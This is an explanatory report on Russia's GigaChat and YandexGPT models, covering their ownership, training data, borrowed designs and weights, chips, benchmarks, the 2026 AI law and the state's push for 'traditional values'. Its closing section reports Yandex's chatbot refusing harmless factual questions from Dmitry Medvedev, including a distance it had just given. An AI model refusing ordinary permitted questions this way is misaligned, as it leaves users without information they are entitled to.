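# GigaChat and YandexGPT as Russia's sovereign alternatives to Western AI

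## What are GigaChat and YandexGPT, and who stands behind them?

GigaChat and YandexGPT are the two best-known Russian families of large language models. These programs are trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets them answer questions and write. GigaChat belongs to Sber, the state-controlled bank formerly known only as Sberbank. YandexGPT belongs to Yandex, the internet company behind Russia's leading search engine, and most people have used it through Alice (Alisa in Russian), the company's voice assistant. Both appeared in spring 2023, about half a year after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sber, Yandex and the Russian government present them as domestic systems that free the country from dependence on Western AI.

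### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot starts with pre-training, the most expensive stage. The developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next word well. The model gains its general knowledge at this stage, along with any slant in the texts. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output, which shapes how it answers and what it declines to discuss. Many developers then add a filter, separate software that checks questions or answers against a list of subjects and blocks or replaces them. The user may then see a canned refusal that the model did not write.

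Yandex described the two training stages when it announced YandexGPT. It pre-trained the model on publicly available books, articles and websites, using its search technology to pick the most useful texts from billions of documents. It then fine-tuned the model on hundreds of thousands of well-written responses, gathered through crowdsourcing and a dedicated team of "AI trainers". Yandex did not mention a filter in the announcement.

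These layers are hard to tell apart from the outside. When a chatbot won't discuss a politician, a filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model, or fine-tuning may have trained the model to decline. A slanted answer may come from the pre-training texts or from the examples the trainers chose. Developers can partly remedy this by publishing open weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with the hardware can run the model without the developer's service and any filters in it.

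### The two launches

Sber announced GigaChat on 24 April 2023. At first, only a small group of testers could use it, after signing up through a closed Telegram channel, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Sberbank Launches Own Version of ChatGPT* (2023). GigaChat was supposed to understand Russian better than ChatGPT and to make images, which ChatGPT could not do at the time. The Moscow Times reported no test scores to support the claim about Russian.

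Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, called GigaChat "a breakthrough for the larger universe of Russian technology" and said it would serve students and even researchers doing serious scientific work, though it was still in closed testing. Gref was minister of economic development during Vladimir Putin's first two presidential terms, and several Western governments have sanctioned him. A month before Gref's remarks, Sber had reported that its 2022 net profit fell by nearly 80%, after the invasion of Ukraine led to its exclusion from the SWIFT payment messaging system and its withdrawal from the European market.

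Yandex instead put YandexGPT straight into its virtual assistant, Alice, on 17 May 2023. People already used Alice in the Yandex app and browser and on the company's smart speakers and televisions. After saying "Alice, let's get creative!", users could ask for a business letter, a travel plan or ideas for a wedding present. Yandex claimed to be the first company in the world to build a language model of this generation into its virtual assistant. It acknowledged that the feature was a beta version that could get facts wrong, and that it took no account of its own earlier replies, so users could not hold a connected conversation with it.

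In its announcement, Yandex said Alice could now write and brainstorm "nearly as effectively as a human expert", but gave no measurement to support the claim. It did not compare Alice with ChatGPT.

### Who owns Sber and Yandex

The Russian state controls Sber through a shareholding. The central bank held the controlling stake until April 2020, when the government bought it for 189.44 roubles a share with money from the National Wealth Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund (The Moscow Times, 2020). Nikolova, in *Sberbank's controlling stake gets sold to Russian Ministry of Finance*, puts the stake at 50% of the bank's capital and 52.32% of the votes. The central bank kept a single share. UNEP FI, the United Nations' partnership with the finance industry, lists the finance ministry's holding as 50% plus one voting share. The two descriptions differ slightly, but under either one the state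 holds a majority of the votes.

The government has no such majority stake in Yandex, but the company's ownership changed completely in the year after YandexGPT appeared. Until 2024 its parent company was Yandex N.V., registered in the Netherlands. Yandex co-founder Arkady Volozh resigned as chief executive in 2022 after the European Union sanctioned him, and later condemned the invasion of Ukraine as "barbaric". Yandex N.V. then sold its Russian business, which made up more than 95% of its revenue and assets, for $5.25 billion, according to EMIS's *Yandex N.V. sells Russian business to consortium led by senior managers*.

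The sale had two stages. Interfax's *Yandex N.V. closes first stage of transaction to sell Yandex's Russian business* (2024) reports that the Dutch company transferred 68% of the shares on 17 May 2024, a year to the day after YandexGPT launched. Another 3.7% had already gone into an employee reward scheme. The remaining 28% followed on 15 July. By then the seller had received $2.8 billion and 162.5 million of its own shares, according to Interfax's *Netherlands-based Yandex N.V. exits capital of Russian Yandex* (2024). The Dutch company's chairman, John Boynton, told The Moscow Times in *Yandex Parent Company Fully Divests from Russia* (2024), "All connections with Russia have now been severed."

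The buyer was an investment fund called Consortium.First, which brought together senior Yandex managers and four other shareholders. According to a news story reproduced in Value The Markets' *Tech company Yandex is selling Russian operations for $5 billion*, up to 50 managers took part, and the oil company Lukoil was among the other investors. In the same story, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov welcomed the agreement and stressed that Yandex's Russian management would remain the main owner. In its Russian-language results, Яндекс (2026) still describes itself as a private business. That accurately describes its share ownership, but a shareholder list cannot show how much informal influence the state has over a company of this importance.

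### What the state pays for

State ownership of Sber does not mean that the state budget paid for GigaChat. The best-documented payments go from Sber to the state. Sber earned a record 1.58 trillion roubles in 2024 and approved 786.9 billion roubles in dividends, according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Approves Record $10Bln Dividend Payout* (2025). The state's half of the dividends is roughly 393 billion roubles.

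Experts put the cost of developing Sber's newest language model at 4–6 billion roubles, according to *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026), an article in the Moscow business daily Vedomosti. Even the upper figure is less than 0.4% of the bank's 2024 profit. Sber could therefore have paid for the model out of its own earnings, although the estimate doesn't show who paid.

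Yandex also spends its own money on AI. Group revenue rose 12% year on year to 411 billion roubles in the third quarter of 2026, but the personal services division's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell 46%. CNews' *«Яндекс» потерял в прибыли из-за увлечений ИИ и музыкой* (2026) attributes the drop to spending on AI and music.

These figures do not establish whether GigaChat or YandexGPT received a state grant, tax break or subsidised loan, so they provide no sound basis for estimating direct state funding for either model.

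The government's support is easier to see in the work it gives GigaChat. Sber has adapted the model to process the questions citizens send to Putin's televised year-end programme. The updated version can ask people for clarification and check the information they give, according to Ведомости's *«Сбер» расширил возможности «Гигачата» для прямой линии с Путиным* (2026). The minister of digital development, Maksut Shadayev, has also shown support in public. At the conference where Sber presented its latest model, he was among the first to sign a manifesto on how programmers should work with AI. A council chaired by a Sber vice-president drew up the manifesto.

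### From the first versions to December 2026

The bank Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on 6 July 2026, following GigaChat 2 and GigaChat 3. Sber's representatives told CNews that the new model was little more than half the size of its predecessor and wrote long texts up to four times faster (*Сбербанк представил GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, 2026). Developers anywhere could download it for free.

GigaChat 4 followed on 26 November 2026, at Sber's annual AI Journey conference in Moscow. Its main new feature is the ability to work as an agent, carrying out tasks with many steps without supervision. According to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), it plans the task, uses tools such as code, files and search, checks the result and corrects its mistakes, and can run in the background for several hours. It can also take in 2,000 to 2,500 pages of text at once, according to a press release on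 ITWeb, *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). In one example, Sber had it write a multiplayer simulation of an operating system, similar to a browser game, and put it on a server from a single instruction.

Faisal (2026) explains in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* that the model has 708 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion for any one piece of text. Sber published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including for profit. On the same day, it released a smaller version with 37 billion parameters under a licence that allows only personal, non-commercial use. In practice, use of the large model is more limited than its licence suggests, because even its more compact format needs sixteen high-end graphics processors with a total of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Americans have to consider US sanctions on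 Sber.

Sber has changed the rivals it compares GigaChat with since 2023. It compared GigaChat 4 with open models from China and the French company Mistral instead of ChatGPT. GigaChat 4 came first in Russian-language dialogue, with 86 points against 82 for Qwen 3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It was far behind on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, with 35.4% against 74.3% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

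Yandex has released several numbered versions of YandexGPT, but its consumer chatbot and newest published model are now called Alice AI. It may still use the YandexGPT name elsewhere, for instance in what it sells to businesses. Yandex released the new model, Alice AI Foundation LLM, on 21 September 2026, with open weights and a licence that permits commercial use. The model has 80 billion parameters, uses 3 billion of them at a time, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to RT's *«Яндекс» создал суверенную языковую модель Alice AI Foundation* (2026). RT, a state broadcaster, called it "sovereign", a word that has had a legal meaning since Russia passed its AI law in 2026.

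The model Yandex published is different from the one that answers people who talk to Alice. It has gone through pre-training only, and Yandex treats it as an experiment for testing designs for a future reasoning model that will let Alice AI carry out tasks for its users, as Открытые системы's *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026) reports. Researchers who download it can study what Yandex's pre-training produced, but not the fine-tuning or any filter in the public service.

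### How many people use them

Alice AI is by far the most popular chatbot in Russia, and GigaChat ranks third or lower, according to two sets of figures from September 2026. Sostav.ru's *Аудитория нейросетей в России выросла более чем в два раза* (2026) reports monthly use, as measured by the research company Mediascope. Geoboost, a firm that tracks how brands appear in chatbots' answers, estimated weekly use for Sostav.ru's *Почти 50 млн россиян еженедельно пользуются нейросетями* (2026).

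| Service | Share of Russians over 12 using it in a month (Mediascope) | Weekly users (geoboost) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice AI | 48% | 30.9 million |
| ChatGPT | not in the top three | 8.2 million |
| DeepSeek | 11% | 6.1 million |
| GigaChat | 5% | 5.7 million |

*Аудитория нейросетей в России выросла вдвое* (Сергеева, 2026) reports that Mediascope's 48% amounts to 59 million people. Mediascope counted only visits to websites and mobile apps, so its figures miss anyone who uses a service only through chatbots in messaging services or AI answers in search engines. Geoboost tried to correct for channels that standard measurements miss, and its GigaChat figure is higher than Mediascope's would suggest. But Geoboost's numbers are estimates reconciled from surveys, traffic data and the companies' own reports, so small differences between services mean little.

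Geoboost attributes 63% of the weekly audience to Russian services, which leaves more than a third to foreign ones. About one in six weekly users uses ChatGPT, and many of them may also use Alice. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek is ahead of GigaChat in both counts, so Russians who avoid Western AI do not necessarily use a Russian model.

Alice also owes much of its lead to being built into Yandex's search engine and browser, which Nikita Khudov, geoboost's chief executive, credits for its reach. But the average Alice AI user makes only 5.3 requests a week, while ChatGPT's users worldwide send 25 messages. Yandex's apps with Alice made the world's top 15, ahead of DeepSeek, in a ranking by the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but the ranking counts monthly users and doesn't show how often they use the apps. *Алиса обошла DeepSeek, Grok и Perplexity в рейтинге Andreessen Horowitz*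 (2026), published in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, presented the result as a national success.

GigaChat has no search engine to bring it users. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment's Russia centre, the economist Aleksei Kiselev calls it a niche product for the domestic market and above all for the state sector. The consumer figures are consistent with a niche domestic product, but they cannot show whether the state sector is its main market, because they count app and website use and leave out ministries and companies that run GigaChat inside their own software.

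## How much of the two models is Russian?

In November 2025 Sber said its approach to GigaChat reflected "true technological sovereignty" (Business Report, 2025). A language model needs training text, a design, trained weights and chips, and a company can get each from a different country. GigaChat's weights appear to be Sber's own work, but most of its documented training text is foreign, and its design draws heavily on work by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yandex built its main Alice AI model on weights trained by Alibaba. Russian developers in general rely on imported chips.

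### Training text

Sber's most detailed account of GigaChat is a paper from its subsidiary SaluteDevices. *GigaChat Family* (Mamedov, Kosarev and colleagues, 2025) describes models pre-trained "from scratch" for Russian. But of the 4.4 trillion tokens of web text used, 63.76% were English and 26.49% Russian. Another 7.80% were Portuguese and 1.90% Arabic, with traces of Kazakh and Uzbek. The pages came from Common Crawl, an American archive of the public web.

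| Source of text | Unique tokens | Tokens used in training, with repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.4 trillion | 5.6 trillion |
| Books, academic articles, encyclopaedias | 630 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Program code | 230 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Synthetic text (written by models) | 9 billion | 81 billion |

The language percentages cover only the web pages, so the Russian share of all the training data is unknown. Much of the code came from StarCoder2, an open international dataset, and the scientific texts included the American medical library PubMed. This mixture makes technical sense because a model can learn facts and reasoning from English and use them in Russian. But it weakens one of the paper's criticisms of YandexGPT, that it is "not fully pre-trained on Russian texts", since by the paper's own figures GigaChat isn't either.

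The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is more distinctively Russian. Sber's team tried more than a hundred versions, and the one with the best average score fits 4.18 characters of Russian into each token, against 3.40 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2.39 for DeepSeek-V2. GigaChat therefore needs about a fifth fewer tokens than GPT-4o for the same Russian text, which makes it cheaper to run.

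Synthetic text became far more important with GigaChat 3. Sber's developers used about 5.5 trillion tokens of it, according to salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, the project's GitHub page. That is more than all the unique text in the table above. The synthetic text includes questions and answers based on existing texts, and millions of mathematics and programming problems with solutions. The page does not name the models that generated it. If some were foreign, GigaChat learned partly from their output, even if Sber never used their weights.

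### Design

GigaChat uses a mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into smaller parts, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The small open model in the 2025 paper has 20 billion parameters but uses only about 3.3 billion at a time. Its router selects from 64 experts, and two more are always active. Mamedov and colleagues found that it trained twice as fast as dense models of similar size and answered with 40% less delay.

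Sber borrowed this design, which its researchers trace to work published in 2017. They say they also followed DeepSeek in how they encouraged experts to specialise. GigaChat 3 borrows more, and salute-developers call it "inspired by DeepSeek V3". They name two further techniques that the models share. Multi-head latent attention compresses what a model stores about the text it has already read, so that long documents take up less memory. Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict several tokens ahead, which speeds up its answers by roughly 40%.

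Sber later changed the design in GigaChat 3.5, keeping latent attention in some layers and replacing it in others with GatedDeltaNet, a published method that needs less computation for long texts. In its model card for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, Sber calls the combination "self-designed", which is fair, although Sber did not design the main parts.

### Weights

A developer that borrows a published design still has to train the model from random weights, which means choosing the training text, finding the chips and paying for all the pre-training. A developer that starts with another company's trained weights skips much of that work and inherits what that company's model has learned, including any slant in the text used to train it.

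Critics have sometimes failed to distinguish between a model's design and its weights. In January 2025 The Moscow Times wrote that DeepSeek's code "forms the basis" for GigaChat MAX, Sber's best model at the time. "Code" could mean the design, the software or the weights. Sber's developers acknowledge using DeepSeek's design, but say they trained GigaChat 3 without any third-party weights.

The available evidence favours Sber. It has published GigaChat 3.5's weights from before fine-tuning and checkpoints saved during training, so outsiders can examine how the model developed. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that GigaChat was the only one not built on Alibaba's Qwen. GigaChat MAX is harder to judge because Sber kept its weights private.

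Yandex has acknowledged using Alibaba's Qwen models. In documentation that bne IntelliNews quotes, the company says it began one training run from Qwen-2.5-32B-base instead of from random numbers. For Alice AI LLM, it started from the much larger Qwen3-235B. Yandex says it does this because a full training cycle then takes about a tenth of the time. The smaller Qwen model is a "base" model, which means it had only been pre-trained, so Yandex would not have inherited Alibaba's fine-tuning with it but would still have inherited the effects of Alibaba's choice of training text.

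Other Russian companies have taken the same route. T-Bank built its T-lite and T-Pro models on Qwen 2.5, then trained them further on Russian data, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. These companies can keep using weights they have already downloaded without Alibaba's permission, but to keep saving time this way, they need Alibaba to continue publishing good models.

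In September 2026 Yandex released two models that it had trained from scratch. Alice AI Search Pretrain underlies the quick AI answers in Yandex's search engine, according to Компьютерра's *«Яндекс» выложил в опенсорс собственную языковую модель* (2026). Alice AI Foundation LLM is an experimental model with 80 billion parameters, which Yandex trained on its own data without anyone else's weights, according to Darth Sahara's *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* (2026). So Yandex can now do without Qwen, at least for models of this size, but the release does not show that it has replaced the Qwen-based model in its chatbot.

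Yandex's business customers also use a lot of foreign AI. On the Yandex AI Studio platform, the company's own models processed only 54% of tokens in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), which cites the business daily Kommersant. Qwen had 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 7.5%. Some of the 54% may also come from models that Yandex developed from Qwen.

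### What the law counts as Russian

Russia's first law devoted to AI turns some of these differences into legal categories. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 8 July 2026, and Putin signed it later that month. It covers large foundation models, which have at least one billion parameters, can do many different tasks at a human level or better, and can serve as a basis for other software. *Sovereign Intelligence* (2026), a critical account from the Ukrainian advocacy group Ukraine Crisis Media Center, reports that an explanatory note names YandexGPT and GigaChat as the Russian products that should be able to compete with ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

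The law creates two categories, "sovereign" and "national". For a model to qualify as either, its developer must be a Russian company in which the state or a Russian citizen without a second nationality controls more than 50% of the votes. The developer must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. The model must also pass a check that it complies with Russian law and traditional values, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

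The categories differ in what the developer may borrow. The maker of a sovereign model must develop it at every stage and be able to reproduce the whole process. According to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that includes the "matrix of initial coefficients", which seems to mean the numbers a model starts with. A company that begins with Qwen's weights could not meet this condition, because it cannot repeat Alibaba's training. A national model may contain foreign components, including whole models, if they are openly licensed.

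In June, SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026), which draws on the business outlet RBC, cited unnamed sources who said that Sber's model met the criteria for "sovereign" and Yandex's for "national". Yandex has since released models trained from scratch, which might now qualify for the stricter "sovereign" category. CNews and RT called the Foundation model "sovereign" in September, but no model had that legal status then.

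As of December 2026, no model has legal status as sovereign or national yet, because the rules on such models take effect only on 1 March 2027. Other parts of the law have applied since 1 September 2026. The government still has to set the procedures for checking and registering models. bne IntelliNews names the Ministry of Digital Development as the law's sole regulator, but it is still unclear who will judge a model's values, or how.

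An earlier draft, from March 2026, was much stricter about training data. It would have required developers to train sovereign and national models only on data of Russian origin, and to employ only Russian citizens to create them. In April, the oil company Rosneft doubted that such models were feasible, according to *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan* (2026) from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. The power grid operator Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon, the online retailer Wildberries & Russ and industry associations also objected.

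The companies argued that all Russian models use foreign components and open datasets, and that there isn't enough openly available Russian text. They expected the rules to raise the cost of adopting AI by 20–40% and double the time it takes to bring products to market. GigaChat could not have met the March rule with the training data described in Sber's paper. The government dropped both requirements in June and cut the bill from 21 articles to 13. A "sovereign" model can therefore learn mostly from foreign text, and none of the criteria the law firms list concerns where its chips were made.

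Developers in both categories can expect financial, property, guarantee and information support, though the government has yet to set the details. They may also train on freely accessible copyrighted works, and the government can give them data from state information systems. In the June version of the bill, the government had to agree the rules for access to this state data with the FSB, the domestic security service.

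The government can also decide where only sovereign or national models may be used. It intends this mainly for sensitive areas such as state information systems, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The law does not ban foreign models elsewhere, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that the list of restricted areas could grow. Systems containing models that existed on 1 March 2027 are exempt until 1 September 2032, provided they process and store their data in Russia.

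Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch and lobbies for the Russian IT industry, said the bill would cement a monopoly of Sber and Yandex and "lead to the collapse of the domestic AI industry". She also said it ignored security and did little to protect citizens' rights. Some others in the industry accepted that parts of the bill were questionable but preferred it to the earlier draft, according to BFM.ru's *Касперская раскритиковала доработанный законопроект об ИИ* (2026). Her concern about monopoly is partly justified, since few Russian companies could pay to pre-train a large model from scratch, but the "national" category leaves room for companies that build on Qwen, such as T-Bank.

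### Chips

Chips are the least Russian part of GigaChat. Sber's team used 32 Nvidia H100 chips to test GigaChat 3.1 Ultra for its March 2026 submission to the Russian benchmark MERA, according to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026). Western sanctions bar their sale to Russia. The entry does not show how Sber got access to the chips or whether they were in Russia.

For several years Russian companies bought such hardware through unofficial channels. These imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta figures reported by bne IntelliNews. A Russian alternative, the Baikal accelerator, is not due until about 2029 or 2030 and already lags behind Nvidia's latest products.

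The remaining option is to buy chips from China. Gref, Sber's chief executive, discussed doing so for GigaChat during Putin's visit there in May 2026, according to Bryanski and Fabrichnaya's Reuters report, *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*. But Chinese manufacturers serve their domestic customers first, and bne IntelliNews reports years-long waits for Russian buyers. Software is another obstacle. Gref's deputy Alexander Vedyakhin told Reuters that existing language models all work with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and that any other chip would struggle to set a new standard.

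T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*, an investigation into AI at Moscow State University, calls Russia's AI technologies sovereign only on paper because the country is replacing its reliance on the United States with reliance on China. The Russia Program makes a similar argument and partly blames American policy. The argument is strong for chips and for the models built on Qwen, but weaker for GigaChat's weights, which Sber would keep even if DeepSeek stopped publishing.

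### How far behind

Sber's 2025 paper reported that its best model performed close to the leading foreign models in Russian. GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.670 on the MERA benchmark, against 0.682 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.677 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.642 for GPT-4o. It beat all three on questions from Russia's school-leaving exam. However, several of the paper's authors had helped create MERA.

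The small open model did much worse in some areas, including programming. It solved 37.8% of the problems on the HumanEval test, while a Qwen model of comparable size solved 85.4%. Sber reported about 87% for its closed MAX model. In *Import AI 417*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) pointed to this result and called the closed models' scores "wildly high" and their performance "dubious". The paper acknowledges that outsiders cannot replicate the closed models' results. Sber later reported about 90% for GigaChat 3, whose weights anyone can download and test. This makes the earlier score more plausible but does not confirm it.

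At a Sber technology conference in September 2026, Gref said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the lag would persist, according to Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026). He blamed limited computing capacity, saying that the winners in AI are those who can run many experiments at once.

Sber's own tests roughly support his six-month estimate. GigaChat 3.5, released in July 2026, averaged 60.1 across 15 tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, which came out in December 2025. But on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 13.48, less than half of DeepSeek V3.2's 29.21. In November, GigaChat 4 did about as badly against a newer DeepSeek model on long programming tasks. Six months may therefore understate the gap for agents.

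The gap in money is far larger. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta plan to invest at least $635 billion in 2026, while all Russian companies together have $1.5–2.5 billion for AI hardware, according to bne IntelliNews. The American figure covers more than AI hardware, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the gap is still very large. xAI's data centre near Memphis alone draws about as much power as all of Russia's data centres combined. Russia's spending on research and development has also hardly changed as a share of GDP since 2010, a longer-standing weakness that Kiselev describes in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

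Russia belongs to a fairly small group of countries that can train a large model from scratch, and GigaChat is the best evidence for it. In late May 2026 Putin went further, saying that Russia was one of only three countries able to develop their own AI models, which they could use in government and defence. Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs the Duma's information policy committee, named the other two as China and the United States. If the claim refers to training a large model from scratch, it is wrong, because France's Mistral does that too.

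Officials and executives also argue that it matters less than it seems to have the most capable model. Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Putin's administration, replied to Gref at the September conference that a model's value depends on how people use it and fit it into real work. Vedyakhin told Reuters in June that Sber's AI would at first be "slower and not as smart" as foreign rivals but would match a customer's values. He added that parameter counts had reached "a saturation point" and that the next step was to compress models. Five months later Sber released GigaChat 4, which has over 60% more parameters than its predecessor.

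## Whose values are the models meant to express?

Russian officials want the country's language models to express "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", but have been much less clear about how such a model should answer questions. In 2024, officials questioned Yandex's chatbot about the war and disagreed about what a good answer would be. Sber offers foreign customers models that fit the customer's own values.

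### The official case

At Sber's AI Journey conference on 24 November 2023, Putin said that many systems trained on Western data reflect "Western ethics, norms of behavior, public policy to which we object", according to the Associated Press. He called the dominance of such technology in Russia dangerous and announced a national AI strategy. He also wanted specialists in the humanities to join the work, the state news agency TASS reported in *West's monopoly on AI 'dangerous' — Putin*.

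Meduza's *'Cancellation in the digital space'* (2023) retells the rest of the speech, in which Putin accused some Western search engines of cancelling Russian culture. He argued that a machine given only English-language data may conclude that Russian science, music and literature do not exist, and that this amounts to a kind of xenophobia. He wanted Russian developers to build on traditional values and on the ideals of writers such as Tolstoy, Dostoevsky and Chekhov. He also said that Russian models should reflect the wisdom of all civilisations.

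Three years later, at the same conference, Putin spoke more about influence over users. He said a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests them to millions of people and shapes their "value code" (RIA Novosti's *Путин: модель ИИ незаметно формирует ценностный код у миллионов людей*, 2026). He asked public bodies and scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training Russian models, and said the sovereignty of "our thinking" was at stake. Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026) quotes him as wanting to prove the advantage of Russian values as well as preserve Russian identity. RT reports that in the same speech he said Russia must itself control how its models behave.

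Much of this argument is sound. Training can give a model a slant, but users may take its fluent answers as neutral. A few private companies control the training of the leading Western models, and Russian users have no say in it. Children may be especially exposed. The education minister, Sergei Kravtsov, says that practically all Russian schoolchildren use AI, mostly foreign models, according to the army broadcaster Zvezda's *В России призвали развивать ИИ для защиты культурного кода* (2026).

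Profile's *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* (2026) describes a Russian study that also supports the argument. The study found that models absorb the cultural values of the people who train them, especially during fine-tuning. GigaChat and YandexGPT, which their makers fine-tune in Russia, reproduced the Russian context more accurately. But the language of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did. A Russian who asks ChatGPT something in Russian may therefore get a less foreign answer than tests in English would suggest.

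Vasily Gromov, a professor at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, says that machine-written text carries cultural assumptions and an "internal politics" that readers miss. But in Goncharov's interview *Языковые модели* (2026), published by the nationalist weekly Zavtra, he opposes banning language models and suggests compulsory labels on machine-written text as a first step.

The official case is a good reason for Russia to have its own models, but a weaker reason for the state to decide which values they express. If unnoticed influence over millions of people is dangerous when an American company has it, it is also dangerous when a Russian ministry or a state-controlled bank does. The 2026 law, with its check on models' values, does nothing to remove that danger.

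### A Russian study of ChatGPT

In *Об идеологических предвзятостях генеративного ИИ* (2026), Olga Baysha and Vladislav Trofimov of the Higher School of Economics looked for Western bias in a single 958-word answer from ChatGPT. They asked the free version of GPT-5, in English, to act as a political consultant on Russian-Ukrainian relations and explain the origins of the conflict, including the roles of Russia and the West in the Maidan protests of 2013–2014 and the war in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine.

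The researchers used two methods of discourse analysis. The first, from the theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, examines which ideas a text links together. ChatGPT linked the Maidan protests with the rule of law, the fight against corruption and a break with rule by oligarchs, but left out the links that opponents of the protests made with extremism and dependence on the West. The second, from the linguist Norman Fairclough, examines a text's assumptions and how its grammar hides who did what. ChatGPT wrote that President Viktor Yanukovych's decision to suspend an agreement with the European Union "triggered protests", which in the researchers' view made the protests seem to have no organisers.

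Baysha and Trofimov also compared the verbs. In ChatGPT's account, Russia "sought to keep" Ukraine in its orbit and used the Minsk peace agreements as leverage, while the West "supported" the protesters' demands and engaged diplomatically. They conclude that ChatGPT told a black-and-white story of good and evil and reproduced the negative image of Russia that was already normal in Western politics.

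The difference in verbs is real, and it shows how wording can favour one side without a false statement. But one answer to one prompt cannot show how ChatGPT usually writes about the war, and the researchers did not put the same question to GigaChat or YandexGPT, or ask it in Russian. The answer was also hardly black and white, since by the researchers' own account it included points that Moscow stresses: that Yanukovych's removal had not followed every constitutional procedure, that people in Donbas feared nationalist policies, and that Russia saw Ukraine's cooperation with NATO as an existential threat.

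The study's standard of neutrality is also disputed. It treats as settled that Ukraine's 2014 change of government was a coup in which radical nationalists played the key role, and it counts ChatGPT's failure to say so as bias. A reader who rejects that account would find much less bias in the same 958 words. The study usefully demonstrates how to examine a model's wording, but it is weak evidence that Russians need a different model.

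### What the official values are

The official list comes from a decree that Putin signed on 9 November 2022. It includes life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family, the priority of the spiritual over the material, mercy, justice, collectivism, historical memory and the unity of Russia's peoples.

Most of the list would not distinguish a Russian chatbot from an American one, because few developers anywhere would object to dignity, mercy or justice. The list also doesn't tell a developer how a model should answer a particular question. A developer could cite historical memory as a reason either to describe a massacre in full or to repeat the government's denial of it. Someone has to interpret the list before anyone can use it to fine-tune or test a model.

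Officials have mostly restated the aim. According to Interfax, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said of the 2026 law's criteria for models that "it was important for us to give Russian AI its own color" to encourage its use in critically important fields. Alexander Zhuravsky, an official in Putin's administration, told Zvezda that only "value-oriented" models could protect the country from distortions of history and the erosion of its cultural code. In 2024 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said that GigaChat and ChatGPT had different understandings of good and evil. None of these statements includes an example of a question that a Russian model should answer differently.

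Gref has recently spoken about a different kind of limit, advising people in October 2026 to take their inner troubles to another person instead of to AI, according to RIA Novosti's *ИИ не может понять внутреннее состояние человека, считает Греф* (2026). His deputy at Sber, Alexander Vedyakhin, is the one who has made values a selling point.

### The argument over Yandex's silence

In May 2024 several officials did give examples. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, had questioned Yandex's chatbot and complained on Telegram about its answers. It would not tell him when the United States had passed a law allowing the seizure of Russian assets, or where to find a monument to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Moscow condemns. It told him it was still learning and did not want to look stupid. It gave the distance from Kyiv to the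 Russian city of Belgorod as 429 km, then refused to answer when he asked again.

Medvedev called the chatbot a "terrible coward". He said its refusals undermined trust in Yandex and gave grounds to regard the company's managers as foreign agents, according to The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot*. The Russian authorities use that label for people and organisations that criticise the Kremlin or the war. Foreign agents may not run for office or publish advertising, so the threat was serious for Yandex, which makes much of its money from adverts. Medvedev made the threat days after Yandex's Russian managers and investors had begun to take over the business from its Dutch parent. The Bell reads it as a warning that staying in Russia after the invasion might no longer be enough to protect them.

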